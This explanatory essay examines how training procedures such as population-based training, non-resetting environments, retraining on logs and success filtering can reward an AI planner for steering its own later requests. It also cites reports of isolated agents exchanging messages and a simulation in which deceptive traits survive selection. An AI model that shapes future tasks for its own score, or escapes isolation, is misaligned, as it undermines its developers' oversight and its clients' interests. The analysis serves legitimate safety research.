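One request to a planning service can affect the next in several ways. Most obviously, a client may return with a factory, a road network or a set of accounts that earlier plans have altered. Test environments for AI agents increasingly include this kind of persistence. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and lasting state in language-model agents, describes a benchmark in which one user identity persists across 26 phone apps. It also notes that agents working on the web or on devices can leave real side effects, such as a sent message or a completed purchase. The benchmarks it examined do not score whether an agent can undo a mistaken side effect.

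Saved notes also connect requests, and they can create the correlation even under one fixed policy. Suppose a planner reads its notes on the last request, repeats the last plan with probability c, and otherwise tosses a coin. The difference between the two shares is c, so the averages favour lock-in once c exceeds one half. A policy-gradient update would still avoid the error if the model's input includes the notes, because it compares the two plans given the same notes.

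Memory also makes it harder to tell what caused a good score. Some web agents save lessons from completed tasks and use them on later ones. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have usually tested these agents in a single run with the tasks in a fixed order, and that this order amounts to an easy-to-hard curriculum that may favour the method. A good result may therefore come partly from the task order and partly from the saved lessons. To check this, the paper also tests two shuffled orders.

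Learned value estimates can also carry old scores forward. If a developer trains a model to predict a plan's score using records from several versions of the planner, and the model's inputs omit the situation each plan inherited, its predictions can reproduce the pooled averages. A planner trained against those predictions would learn the same error even if it generated all its plans afresh.

Replayed logs raise the same problem more directly, and how serious it is depends on how training uses them. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to operate phone apps and collects its experience from many cloud-hosted phones in a central buffer. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gives a record more weight if the current policy is more likely to make the recorded choice than the policy that originally made it. In the factory, exact weights would restore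 the half-point lead of open plans, because each version's weighted records would then reflect the same mix of plans. PPO limits the effect of large weights to keep its updates small, so the correction is reliable only for records from a policy similar to the current one.

### Training environments that do not fully reset

A reset is supposed to remove the state left by earlier requests. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that resets let a developer sample attempts repeatedly from controlled starting conditions. A reset can also undo changes to the environment and so break the link between earlier actions and later observations. Meinert and colleagues exclude resets from their target setting because they want agents that learn throughout one uninterrupted lifetime. A developer who wants a myopic planner, however,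 needs those links broken.

Beechey and colleagues use phones that take several minutes to restore fully, so after each episode the environment only returns to the home screen. Files and clipboard contents may survive into the next episode. Social media posts are stored outside the phone, and nobody can reverse them from the device. The researchers consider this persistence useful because it should teach the model to handle realistic conditions.

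They still apply periodic full resets, because accumulated changes could otherwise make a limited set of tasks trivial. As with the factory's extra point, an attempt could then score well because an earlier attempt had already done some of the work. The model sees only screenshots, so a leftover file in a folder it has not opened could be a hidden situation like the one in the Q-learning experiment. For tasks with preconditions or side effects, the system can also require the model to set up the phone beforehand and clean up afterwards, for example by deleting a file it created. The next episode's starting point then depends partly on how well the model cleans up.

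Developers can restore an environment more fully when all of it is software. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for language models, runs each attempt in its own small virtual machine, restored from a snapshot saved after a single setup. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from failures during agent training, saves an agent's files and running processes together with the matching point in the model's text history. It can then recover from a crash without repeating the agent's actions, which could duplicate their lasting effects. Belayer doesn't restore outside systems, but it uses a sandbox to protect them from the agent's actions. A real factory is an outside system, and a snapshot can't restore it.

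### Runs that are not isolated from one another

State can also pass between attempts that run at the same time. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) trains models to edit Excel workbooks, and each training batch contains many attempts at the same or related tasks. The paper explains that if these attempts shared a workbook, one could overwrite another's edits, leak information to it, or corrupt the file that determines its score. The system therefore gives every attempt its own directory and rejects any tool call without a valid workspace identifier, so that a mistake cannot send the attempt back to a shared folder.

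Simultaneous attempts sampled independently from one policy do not by themselves create a false preference for lock-in. As with fresh samples, whatever an attempt inherits from the others is unrelated to its own choice of plan and so mostly adds noise. But if an attempt can read and copy what another did, their choices become correlated, as they do when a planner follows its old notes.

Tasks with separate numbers or containers can still share state. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 deployment cases from 15 public code repositories. In one case, the default settings let data pass between containers that appeared separate, while another system gave each run its own network and blocked the transfer. Some web environments used shared application accounts, and separate browser sessions still used the same database. Objects that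 one run leaves in such a database can affect a later run, even if the two never overlap in time. In one benchmark's scoring process, different attempts at the same task reused a workspace and could overwrite each other's files.

Wu and colleagues identified routes that information could take, but did not estimate how often agents use them. Still, isolation depends on engineering and can fail in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents a case where roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

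## Selecting planners by their results over many requests

Developers usually train several versions of a planner, compare their results, and continue with the better ones. Each version may learn only from the score of the current request, but the comparison usually comes after many requests. By then a planner's early plans have affected its later scores, so a planner that has made its factory easy to maintain has an advantage. The gradient updates to each planner are the inner loop, and the slower process of comparing and keeping planners is the outer loop.

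### How population-based training works

Population-based training is a widely known outer loop, and most of the evidence on this question comes from it. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, which are settings that gradient training does not adjust, such as the learning rate (the size of each training update).

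Many models train in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters, and each repeats a cycle of four operations:

1. *Step* is a gradient update.
2. *Eval* measures how well the model currently performs, for instance by its average score per episode.
3. *Exploit* compares the model with the rest of the population once it has trained for long enough. If the model is doing badly, the algorithm overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one.
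4. *Explore* changes the copied hyperparameters slightly at random, and training continues from there.

At the end, the developer takes the model with the best measured performance.

The measure in *eval* can differ from the quantity the gradient updates improve. Jaderberg and colleagues consider this an advantage, because developers often care about something they cannot train on directly, such as a standard rating of translation quality. They add that the two measures should be correlated. In the factory the two conflict, because choosing more lock-in plans lowers the score of the current request and raises the scores the outer loop compares later.

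The outer loop also has a limited horizon. It favours whichever model is ahead at the time of comparison, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that this greediness can lower performance later in training. Well-chosen manual schedules, which often keep the learning rate high for a long time before reducing it, produce better networks than population-based training does. For a planning service, though, a horizon of even a few requests is long enough for the outer loop to reward lock-in.

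### Two factories and ten requests

Suppose two planners each serve one factory, and the developer compares them after ten requests. At both factories, the plan before the first request was open. One planner always chooses open plans and scores −1/2 each time, for a total of −5. The other always chooses lock-in plans and scores −1 on the first request and 0 on the remaining nine, for a total of −1. The developer replaces the first planner with a copy of the second, so both factories now get lock-in plans.

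The same thing happens with planners that mix the two kinds of plan. If a planner chooses a lock-in plan with probability p on each request, its expected total over the ten requests is −5 + 4p. Each lock-in plan loses half a point immediately, and each one before the tenth request adds a point to the next request. The expected total is −4.2 for a planner with p = 0.2 and −2.6 for one with p = 0.6.

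Suppose the gradient updates lower each planner's p by 0.05 over the ten requests. The planners end at 0.15 and 0.55, which lowers their average from 0.40 to 0.35. The developer then replaces the planner at 0.15 with a copy of the one at 0.55, which raises the average to 0.55. The population has moved toward lock-in even though training moved both planners toward open plans.

Luck affects the comparison but doesn't cancel the effect. On ten-request totals, the planner that chooses lock-in 60% of the time is ahead about nine times in ten. In their two toy problems, Krueger and colleagues used only the score on the last step of the interval, which is a noisier measure. By that measure, the same planner would be ahead in 52% of comparisons, behind in 29% and tied in the rest, an advantage that still accumulates over many comparisons.

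After the copying, however, the two planners have the same parameters, so they will differ little at the next comparison. Population-based training randomly changes the hyperparameters but not the parameters. Any new difference in p can come only from noise in the updates or from unequal learning rates, and meanwhile the gradient lowers p in both planners. With only two planners, lock-in would probably fade again. A large population starts with more differences and keeps them for longer.

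### The outer-loop experiments of 2020

Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to the two toy problems in which learners had behaved myopically without it. Every T inner-loop steps, the algorithm replaced the lowest-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the top 20%, then randomly changed every learner's learning rate.

In one of the problems, a learner predicts two random numbers, and a prediction above 0.5 for the second stops the first from varying at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that predicts 0 for each has a total expected squared error of 2, while one that always predicts just above 0.5 for the second has an error of about 1.25. The outer loop compares errors that include the benefit of earlier predictions, so it favours the learner that predicts above 0.5.

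The other problem is the prisoner's dilemma behind the factory's scores. Learners in large populations often failed both tests, although neither the inner loop nor the scoring had changed. As Krueger and colleagues had expected, failures became more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. In the dilemma, population-based training produced the unwanted behaviour only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough.

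They attribute the effect of population size to outliers, since a larger population is more likely to contain a learner with exceptional long-run results, and the outer loop then spreads that learner through the population. In their set-up, each learner's policy is one number, drawn at the start from a normal distribution and converted into a probability. If the learners were factory planners, the one most inclined to lock-in would typically start with a lock-in probability of about 82% in a population of 10, 92% in a population of 100, and 96% in a population of 1,000. These extreme planners are also the hardest for gradient training to correct, because the expected update to the underlying number is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the lock-in probability. At 96%, the update is less than a sixth of its size at 50%.

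In this environment, early plans need only one extra request to produce their benefit. Lengthening the interval between rounds of copying beyond that mainly gives the gradient more time to undo the lock-in tendency before the next round, and leaves fewer rounds in the whole run.

The outer loop could also favour lock-in indirectly through the learning rate. A planner that starts out inclined to lock-in will keep that inclination for longer if its learning rate is low. When the outer loop copies that planner for its good results, it copies the low learning rate too. The experiments did not isolate this effect, but Krueger and colleagues cite earlier work in which meta-learning, the use of an outer loop to improve how a model learns, raised performance by keeping the inner loop from converging.

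To test whether population-based training caused the unwanted behaviour, they replaced it with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop, which adjusted the parameters to raise the summed reward of the last T steps. The behaviour still appeared, but only when T was greater than 1, as the arithmetic for longer episodes predicts. Copying and competition are therefore not needed to produce it. Any sufficiently strong process that adjusts a planner according to its total reward over several requests can do so.

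### Selection after every request

Population-based training failed the dilemma even at T = 1, where the outer loop compares learners after every step and uses only the latest reward. A longer time scale therefore cannot explain the failure. Krueger and colleagues attribute it to the correlation between a planner's current policy and the situation it inherited, which also misled their Q-learner. They illustrate this with an example that has five learners and no inner loop.

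In factory terms, five planners all choose lock-in plans and score 0. Planner 1 then switches to open plans. Its factory is still easy to maintain, so it scores 1/2 and the algorithm copies it over planner 2. On the next request, planner 2 scores 1/2 for the same reason, while planner 1 has to deal with a factory that its own open plan left harder to maintain, and scores −1/2. Krueger and colleagues end their example there, with planner 2 copied back over planner 1 and the cycle repeating. The scores can be carried further, with one planner replaced after each request:

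| Request | Planners choosing open plans | Scores of planners 1 to 5 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 copied over 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | −1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 copied over 1 (no change) |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | −1/2, −1/2, 0, 0, 0 | 3 copied over 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −1, −1/2, 0, 0, 0 | 3 copied over 1 (no change) |
| 5 | 2 | 0, −1/2, 0, 0, 0 | 3 copied over 2 |
| 6 | none | 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 copied over 2 (no change) |

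From the seventh request on, all five planners choose lock-in plans and score 0 again. Open plans never spread beyond two planners, because an open planner does well only on the request that follows a lock-in plan.

Comparing planners after every request preserves lock-in where it is already common, but does not help a single lock-in planner spread. A lock-in planner among four open ones scores −1 on its first request, and the algorithm immediately replaces it. This helps explain why starting conditions matter so much when the intervals between comparisons are very short. If the comparison comes after ten requests instead, the lock-in planner scores 0 on its tenth request, while the others score −1/2. The algorithm then copies it over one open planner per comparison, so if no gradient updates intervene, all five planners choose lock-in plans after four comparisons.

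Selection can occur without a population or a record of past scores. Ofer's algorithm randomizes a model's weights after any failed episode. It uses only the current episode's result, yet it still ends in lock-in at the factory. If success means a score of at least 0, a planner succeeds exactly when its previous plan was lock-in, whichever plan it chooses now. After the first request, a planner that chooses lock-in plans with probability p succeeds on the next ten requests with probability p¹⁰, which is about 0.1% at p = 0.5, 35% at p = 0.9 and 90% at p = 0.99. The algorithm replaces each planner that fails with a random one, so it spends most of its time on planners that almost always choose lock-in.

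Ofer suggested checking whether a parameter value is more likely to last to the end of training if it leads to behaviour that helps in future episodes. Christiano's test is nearly the same, and checks whether an algorithm would be more likely to produce a policy that raises later scores. Population-based training would be, because a planner that makes its own later requests easier has a better record when planners are compared. The test doesn't depend on what information the algorithm uses or where the developer drew the episode boundary, so it can be applied to procedures that nobody would describe as an algorithm.

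### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a more elaborate environment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. One user arrives at each step, and loyal types arrive more often. A small neural network is trained only to predict which article the user will click, and the site uses its prediction to choose the top article. The user's type then becomes more or less loyal, depending on how much it likes that article, and more interested in the article's topic.

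The experiment ran each of 20 trials twice, with and without the outer loop, using the same random seeds. Every trial had 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site and the same initial users. Every ten steps, the outer loop compared the learners' accuracy and replaced the worse learners with copies of the better ones, leaving the hyperparameters unchanged.

Accuracy rose faster with the outer loop. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the site. Krueger and colleagues ran the trials long enough to reach this stage so they could show that the extra shift lasted.

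Some shift is inevitable because the simulation makes users respond to what they read, and a shift occurred even without the outer loop. The experiment shows only that copying the more accurate learners made the shift faster and, for interests, larger. This pattern also depends on the types of user starting out about equally common and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60%. At low accuracy, learners with the outer loop caused less shift than those without it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong learners can respond to the incentive that the outer loop reveals. If so, a trial with weak planners could make an outer loop look safe. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of strength in this environment. An audience of one type is easier to predict, so high accuracy may be partly a result of the shift, and the experiment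 doesn't separate this effect from that of the learner's strength.

### Tuning, trials and competition

Most developers select among versions less formally. They try several hyperparameters, keep one of the checkpoints saved during training, or give two versions to different users in an A/B test. Clients then choose between competing developers' services. The AI safety textbook page *evolutionary pressures* argues that AI development probably meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later generations inherit some of the variation, and some variants spread more successfully than others. The argument rests partly on the fact that developers build varied systems and copy desirable behaviour from one generation into the next.

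Even when these conditions hold, selection favours lock-in only if a version's record includes the later effects of its own plans. If a developer chooses between checkpoints by testing them all on the same stored requests, a lock-in plan scores half a point lower on every request and brings no later benefit, so selection adds to the pressure toward open plans. If the developer instead tries out each checkpoint for some months in its own factory, the lock-in version has the better record.

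The result of an A/B test can depend on what the developer randomizes. Suppose one version always chooses open plans and the other always chooses lock-in. If each factory stays with one version, the open version averages −1/2 and the lock-in version settles at 0. If a coin toss decides which version answers each request, both versions inherit the same mix of situations, and the open version averages 0 while the lock-in version averages −1/2. The winner changes even though the planners and the scoring are the same in both tests. A developer might well randomize by factory to spare clients abrupt changes of style.

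Hyperparameter tuning can work against myopia more directly. Suppose a developer trains one planner with a discount factor of 0 and another with 0.9, then keeps the setting with the better average over a year. The first planner learns to choose open plans and averages −1/2. The second learns to choose lock-in plans and averages 0, so the developer keeps 0.9. The developer may regard the change as routine tuning, without wanting a far-sighted planner.

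Competition between services favors what clients reward. Drexler warns that when a developer's success is measured by demand for its system's output, the most appealing advice wins even if it is harmful. He compares this to news stories that spread regardless of truth and foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health. A service that makes its clients' factories easy to maintain would have an impressive maintenance record to show new clients.

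These procedures differ in how much selection they supply. Choosing the best of 16 candidates provides at most four bits, enough to find a trait that one candidate in 16 already has. Finding a trait that appears in one candidate in a million would take about 20 bits. By this count, a few rounds of informal testing could strengthen an existing tendency toward lock-in but could hardly build an elaborate strategy from nothing. Population-based training can supply far more selection because it repeatedly compares many learners within one run.

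The count is less reassuring for a choice like the discount factor, though. Choosing between 0 and 0.9 provides only one bit, but gradient training then turns the planner toward lock-in. Settings that determine how far credit extends therefore deserve close attention even though they have few options.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines the effects of selection strength in a simulation where each AI model is a collection of beliefs. Every belief has a true value, which may be negative, and a separate effect on the model's test score. Models with better test scores leave more copies in the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if its true value is negative but it raises the score. In the simplest version, with no correlation between a belief's true value and its effect on the score, a quarter of the initial beliefs should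 be deceptive. After selection, the deceptive share averaged 35% over 50 runs, compared with zero when the correlation was perfect.

In this version of Eicher's simulation, stronger selection mostly changed how fast the population settled and had little effect on where it ended up. Deceptive beliefs averaged between 19% and 21% at every strength tested. Weak informal selection in the factory may not end up in the same place as population-based training, however, because gradient updates there keep pushing toward open plans, while nothing in the simulation works against the selected trait. If selection is too weak to outpace those updates, lock-in never becomes established. The simulation also has no tasks that the models' own outputs change, so it supports only the general point that selection on a test score can preserve harmful traits that score well.

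Nobody seems to have measured the important quantities for real planning services, such as how much candidate versions differ in their tendency to shape later requests, how long developers observe them before choosing, and how quickly further training removes the tendency. Krueger's toy policies had only one or two adjustable numbers, and the news recommender was a small network, so these experiments can't show how much informal selection it would take to change a large language model that writes plans.

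### Rewarding later episodes on purpose

Some developers directly reward a model for using one episode to do better in the next. The approach goes back at least to RL² in 2016, which trained a network across several episodes of a task and let it keep its internal state between them. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* applies the idea to language models with a training method called ORBIT.

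In ORBIT, a model plays three episodes of the same task, such as a game of Wordle or Minesweeper, and can read the transcript of its earlier attempts. Its reward is the number of episodes in which it succeeds. For each task, ORBIT samples four of these three-episode series and compares each series' reward with the average of the four. The resulting credit applies to the whole series, so a move in the first episode gains credit if it leads to success in the third.

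The paper trained a model with 8 billion parameters on five games and tested it on two unfamiliar ones, finding a way through a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. A comparison model had the same training games but a reward for one episode at a time. These were the success rates in the third episode:

| | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Reward for single episodes | 45% | 21% |
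| Reward for all three episodes | 55% | 59% |

On Mastermind, training on single episodes slightly lowered the model's success rate in the third attempt, while training on the series more than doubled it. The ORBIT model, which was trained on the series, also explored more after a failure, visiting an average of 4.69 new states in the second episode, compared with 4.11 for the model trained on single episodes and 1.64 for the original model.

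ORBIT's gains grew with model size, mostly in the third episode. In the first episode, the gains were modest, and the largest model (14 billion parameters) sometimes did worse than a smaller one. The paper suggests that larger models may use early attempts to gather information, at the expense of immediate success. Accepting a lower score now to get higher scores later would be cross-episode optimization in the full sense.

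However, the drop is weak evidence for it. To compare sizes, the researchers reported the checkpoint from the first 100 training steps with the best third-episode success rate. This choice ignores first-episode results, so it could favour a checkpoint that happened to do badly in the first episode, whatever the model had learned to do. It also shows how an ordinary choice of checkpoint can select for performance in later episodes.

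ORBIT shows that a language model can learn to use what it finds out in one episode in the next, and that the reward for the series affects how well it does this. The experiments don't test the factory's problem, because every game resets and the model can pass on information but can't make a later maze easier.

### Habits or foresight

Selection might produce two kinds of lock-in planner. One habitually chooses plans like those that did well in the past, without calculating their effect on later requests. The other forecasts how each plan will affect later requests and chooses accordingly. Both can have the same record during training, and alignment researchers disagree about which to expect.

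An outer loop may favor habits over forecasting because it copies whatever did well under the training conditions, and a simple tendency toward certain plans may be enough. Forecasting helps only if the forecasts are accurate and worth the computation they require. Factories and cities are much harder to predict than a Go board, and even in Go, where the rules are fixed and nothing is hidden, opponents have beaten strong programs by leading them into positions that the programs evaluated incorrectly.

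However, a habit that stops working persists until it has caused enough losses for training or selection to remove it. A forecasting planner can avoid losses that it predicts, and it can use an opportunity that never came up in training. If the population contains both kinds of planner and planning is useful for the task, the forecasting planner should have the better record. Inaccurate estimates are a problem for habits too, since a habit also relies on an implicit guess about what will work. Some systems also look ahead by design. A Go program that searches through possible moves keeps doing so whatever outer loop tunes its settings.

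A planning service is closer to the Go program than to a bundle of habits, because its job is to predict the results of plans. Selection would only have to change which predicted results affect the choice, since the ability to predict is already there. Per-request gradients lower w, the weight a far-sighted planner puts on the next request's score, while an outer loop with a long enough interval favours planners with w above 1/2. If candidate versions already differ in w, a small amount of selection could be enough to matter. It is unknown whether real planners contain anything like w, or whether it varies between versions.

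The existing experiments can't settle the dispute. Each policy in the 2020 dilemma was a single number, which can only encode a habit, so every failure there was a habit. ORBIT's models can reason in words, and in one maze transcript the model refers to its two failed attempts before choosing a new route. This is evidence that the model uses past episodes, but not that it prepares for future ones.

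A developer could tell the two apart by changing what a plan leads to. If a request states that another firm will take over maintenance afterwards, a planner that chooses lock-in loses half a point and gains nothing later. A planner with a habit of lock-in will still tend to choose it, while a forecasting planner that cares about its own later scores will choose the open plan. If the factory instead offers a way to make the next request easier that is unlike anything in training, the forecasting planner is more likely to find it.

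## Retraining a deployed planner on situations its own plans produced

The developer of a deployed planning service will retrain it from time to time on data that the service's own plans have shaped. The service logs each request, the plan and its score, and the requests describe factories that earlier plans have changed. After some months, the developer decides which records to keep, trains a new version on them and releases it. The new version's plans then change the factories again.

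This loop rewards different plans depending on how the developer uses the log. Refitting trains the new version to score well on each of the latest requests separately. Filtering keeps only the records of successful plans and trains the new version to imitate them. Release selection compares whole versions by their results over a deployment period. The same log can lead to open plans under refitting and to lock-in plans under filtering or release selection.

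### Refitting to the latest requests

The theory of retraining comes from a branch of machine learning that studies predictions that influence what they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of model. A performatively stable model has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest expected loss when every candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

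Suppose the maintenance service also forecasts whether each job will finish on time. Half the jobs are simple and half are difficult. If the service forecasts 50% for every job, simple jobs finish on time 70% of the time and difficult ones 30%. But managers act on the forecasts. Each point by which a forecast exceeds 50% raises the real chance by a fifth of a point, perhaps because managers order the parts sooner, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount. The loss is the squared error of the forecast. (This is a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues with numbers filled in.)

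The developer starts with forecasts of 50% and refits after every period. For simple jobs, the forecasts go from 50% to 70%, 74% and 74.8%, and they approach 75%. At that point the forecast is stable, because a forecast of 75% produces a real chance of 75%. The optimal forecast is different:

| | Forecast for simple jobs | Real chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
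| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast misses the actual success rate by almost seven points, yet its average error is lower than that of the 75% forecast. Exaggerated forecasts push simple jobs closer to certain success and difficult jobs closer to certain failure, and outcomes near certainty are easier to predict. Refitting does not find the optimal forecast and would not keep it. If the developer deployed a forecast of 83.3%, the new data would show a 76.7% success rate, the next version would forecast 76.7%, and later versions would return to 75%.

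Even after refitting, the forecasts changed the jobs. Simple jobs now finish on time 75% of the time instead of 70%. Training did not reward this change, and checking the forecast's accuracy would not reveal it, because a stable forecast matches the outcomes exactly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

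Refitting does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if the loss and the shift in the data satisfy certain bounds. The loss must curve upward everywhere at a rate of at least γ as the parameters change, and its slope may change by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or the data. A change of one unit in the parameters may shift the data distribution by at most ε, measured as the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Refitting converges if ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is one fifth in the forecasting example.

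Convergence can fail if any one of these assumptions does not hold. One of their counterexamples fits a service that forecasts congestion on a road. Drivers fill the road when the service forecasts that it will be clear and avoid it when the service forecasts a jam. Each refit predicts the opposite of the previous one, so traffic alternates indefinitely between that road and another route. Such a planner would keep disrupting its own later requests without gaining anything.

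### The stable and the optimal planner in the factory

In the factory, an open plan scores half a point more than a lock-in plan on every request, whatever the previous version left behind, so one round of refitting produces a planner that always chooses open plans. That planner is stable but averages −1/2, while the optimal planner, which always chooses lock-in plans, averages 0. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss curves strongly enough, but their bound does not apply here because the factory's average score is linear in the probability of lock-in.

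Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the optimal model's advantage into learning and steering. If φ is the deployed model and θ a candidate to replace it, the candidate's loss on its own data is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the brackets is the loss on current data, which learning reduces. The bracketed term is the change in loss from moving the data, which is steering. Suppose φ always chooses open plans, θ always chooses lock-in plans, and each lost point counts as a loss of 1. On the requests that φ leaves behind, θ loses one point per request and φ loses half a point. θ's own requests are a point easier, so the bracketed term is −1 and θ's total loss is 0. Refitting compares candidates only by the term before the brackets, just as a per-request gradient leaves out the situation term.

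Researchers in this field usually regard the stable model as second best. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that it can be far from optimal and develop algorithms that directly minimize the loss after deployment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses policies whose deployment changes both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions, and shows that repeated retraining can converge to a stable policy if those changes are smooth. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes all earlier work in this line for stopping at the stable policy, and seeks an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. Applied to the factory with its present scores, such an algorithm would find lock-in, so a developer who wants the factory to stay flexible should be content with the stable planner.

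### What refitting depends on

The factory result assumes that the developer can work out how each kind of plan would score on the same requests. Logs do not always allow this. If they mix records from several versions and omit what each plan inherited, they can make lock-in plans look better, as in the pooled averages for two versions of the planner. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical case with a similar cause. Patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had already treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that relaxed their treatment because of this prediction would harm them. A maintenance planner could similarly reduce inspections of a machine that looks reliable only because earlier plans had it inspected often.

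A change in the mix of requests is less of a problem by itself. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves for squared loss that deployment can change how often each situation arises without changing the refitted model, provided the model is flexible enough to fit each situation separately and every situation still occurs. The second condition can fail in the factory. If a service chooses only lock-in plans for a year, no request in that year's log follows an open plan, except perhaps the first, so the log contains almost no information about how to maintain a flexible factory.

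Hardt also considers outcomes that the model influences strongly. In his basic case, the average outcome is αf* + βh, where f* is a part that does not depend on the model (the quality of a video, for example), h is the deployed prediction, and β is the strength of the feedback. This β is different from the one in the convergence condition. With a penalty δ on large predictions, each refit multiplies the distance to the fixed point by β/(1 + δ). If β = 1.5, refitting would diverge without a penalty, but with δ = 1 the factor is 0.75 and it converges. The fixed point is proportional to f*, so repeated refitting recovers the part of the outcome that the model did not cause, up to a scaling factor.

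In this setting, a developer can measure the feedback by comparing three successive versions. The forecasts for simple jobs moved from 70% to 74% and then to 74.8%, so the second change was one fifth of the first. That ratio equals the strength of the managers' response. The developer can calculate this ratio before the forecasts have settled, but Hardt shows that it no longer isolates the feedback if the environment is also changing for other reasons.

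Real factories change for many other reasons, and their condition reflects earlier versions' plans as well as the latest version's. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) lets the data depend on the whole history of deployed models, and notes that repeatedly using one model may keep shifting the data because people adapt at different speeds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends a stability analysis to this case without restricting how the data depend on earlier models. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the mix of users changes with the model's accuracy for each group. If clients leave a planning service that plans badly for them, its next log will contain fewer of their requests, and refitting will give their problems less weight, even though no version tried to drive them away.

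### Keeping only the successful plans

While the developer refits a model on a stored log, the model can't change the log. Krueger and colleagues mention such offline training as a common way to hide incentives, but say it can be brittle if practitioners don't understand which changes would reveal those incentives. Deleting the failures from the log is one such change, though it looks like ordinary data cleaning.

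Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, studied this kind of filtering with a 4-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains: Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks), Rovers (directing robots that collect samples and take pictures on Mars), and Sokoban (pushing boxes through a grid of walls). A separate program checked each plan. The researchers discarded the failures, combined the successes with those of all earlier generations, and trained the next generation on the result. If several generations had solved the same problem, the researchers kept only the shortest plan, breaking ties by choosing the one with the least written reasoning.

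After five rounds, the model solved three to five times as many problems:

| Domain | Solved by the original model | Solved by the fifth generation | Solved in all three runs, original and fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 154.0 | 5 and 38 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 205.6 | 1 and 105 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 96.6 | 9 and 60 |

The two middle columns are averages over three runs. Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. The amount of written reasoning hardly changed, although it often grows in reinforcement learning.

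Memorisation cannot account for much of the result in Blocksworld, even though the test problems were the same ones that supplied the training plans. The fifth generation trained on 356 plans, at most one per problem, but solved only 154 problems on average, so it failed on many problems whose solutions it had seen in training.

### Whether filtering acts as a reward

Corrêa and colleagues claim that the filter acts as an implicit reward, and they prove it for the simple case where every successful plan earns a reward of 1 and every failure earns 0. REINFORCE multiplies each plan's contribution to the update by its reward, so failures add nothing. Training a model to imitate the successes adds up the same contributions but divides by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. The two updates therefore have the same direction and differ only in size.

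This equivalence is exact for plans that the current model has just produced. But in the experiment, each generation restarted from the original model and trained on plans from all earlier generations. The proof covers those plans by giving each one an extra weight, which is larger if the older version was more likely than the current model to produce it. So the filter does act as a reward, but a more complicated one than "correct or incorrect". It also favors what earlier versions tended to do, and because it prefers short plans, it gives no reward to a correct plan once a shorter one exists.

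A comparison without the filter supports the claim. When Corrêa and colleagues trained on all plans, good and bad, the fifth generation had 4,017 plans to learn from but solved 79.3 Blocksworld problems, compared with 154.0 with the filter. About a quarter of the improvement appeared without the filter, and they attribute that part to better command of the problem format and instructions.

Corrêa and colleagues regard the implicit reward as a safety risk. When users decide which outputs to publish or reuse, they filter the next model's training data and so create a reward that the developer never wrote down. That reward could work against safety training, and a bias in the filter could accumulate over generations of models. According to the researchers, GPT-3.5's training data already included web text that people had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share.

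The experiment cannot show whether filtering teaches a planner to shape its later tasks, because the 1,000 problems stayed the same in every generation. Unlike a factory's plans, none of the planner's plans made a later problem easier.

### When the filter favours lock-in

In the factory, the effect of a filter depends on where the developer sets the threshold for success and on how much the logged planners differ. Lock-in plans make up half of the log in both columns below, and the figures give their share among the plans that pass:

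| Score needed to pass | One version that chooses lock-in half the time | Equal records from versions at 95% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 33% | 48% |
| 0 | 50% | 90.5% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 0% |

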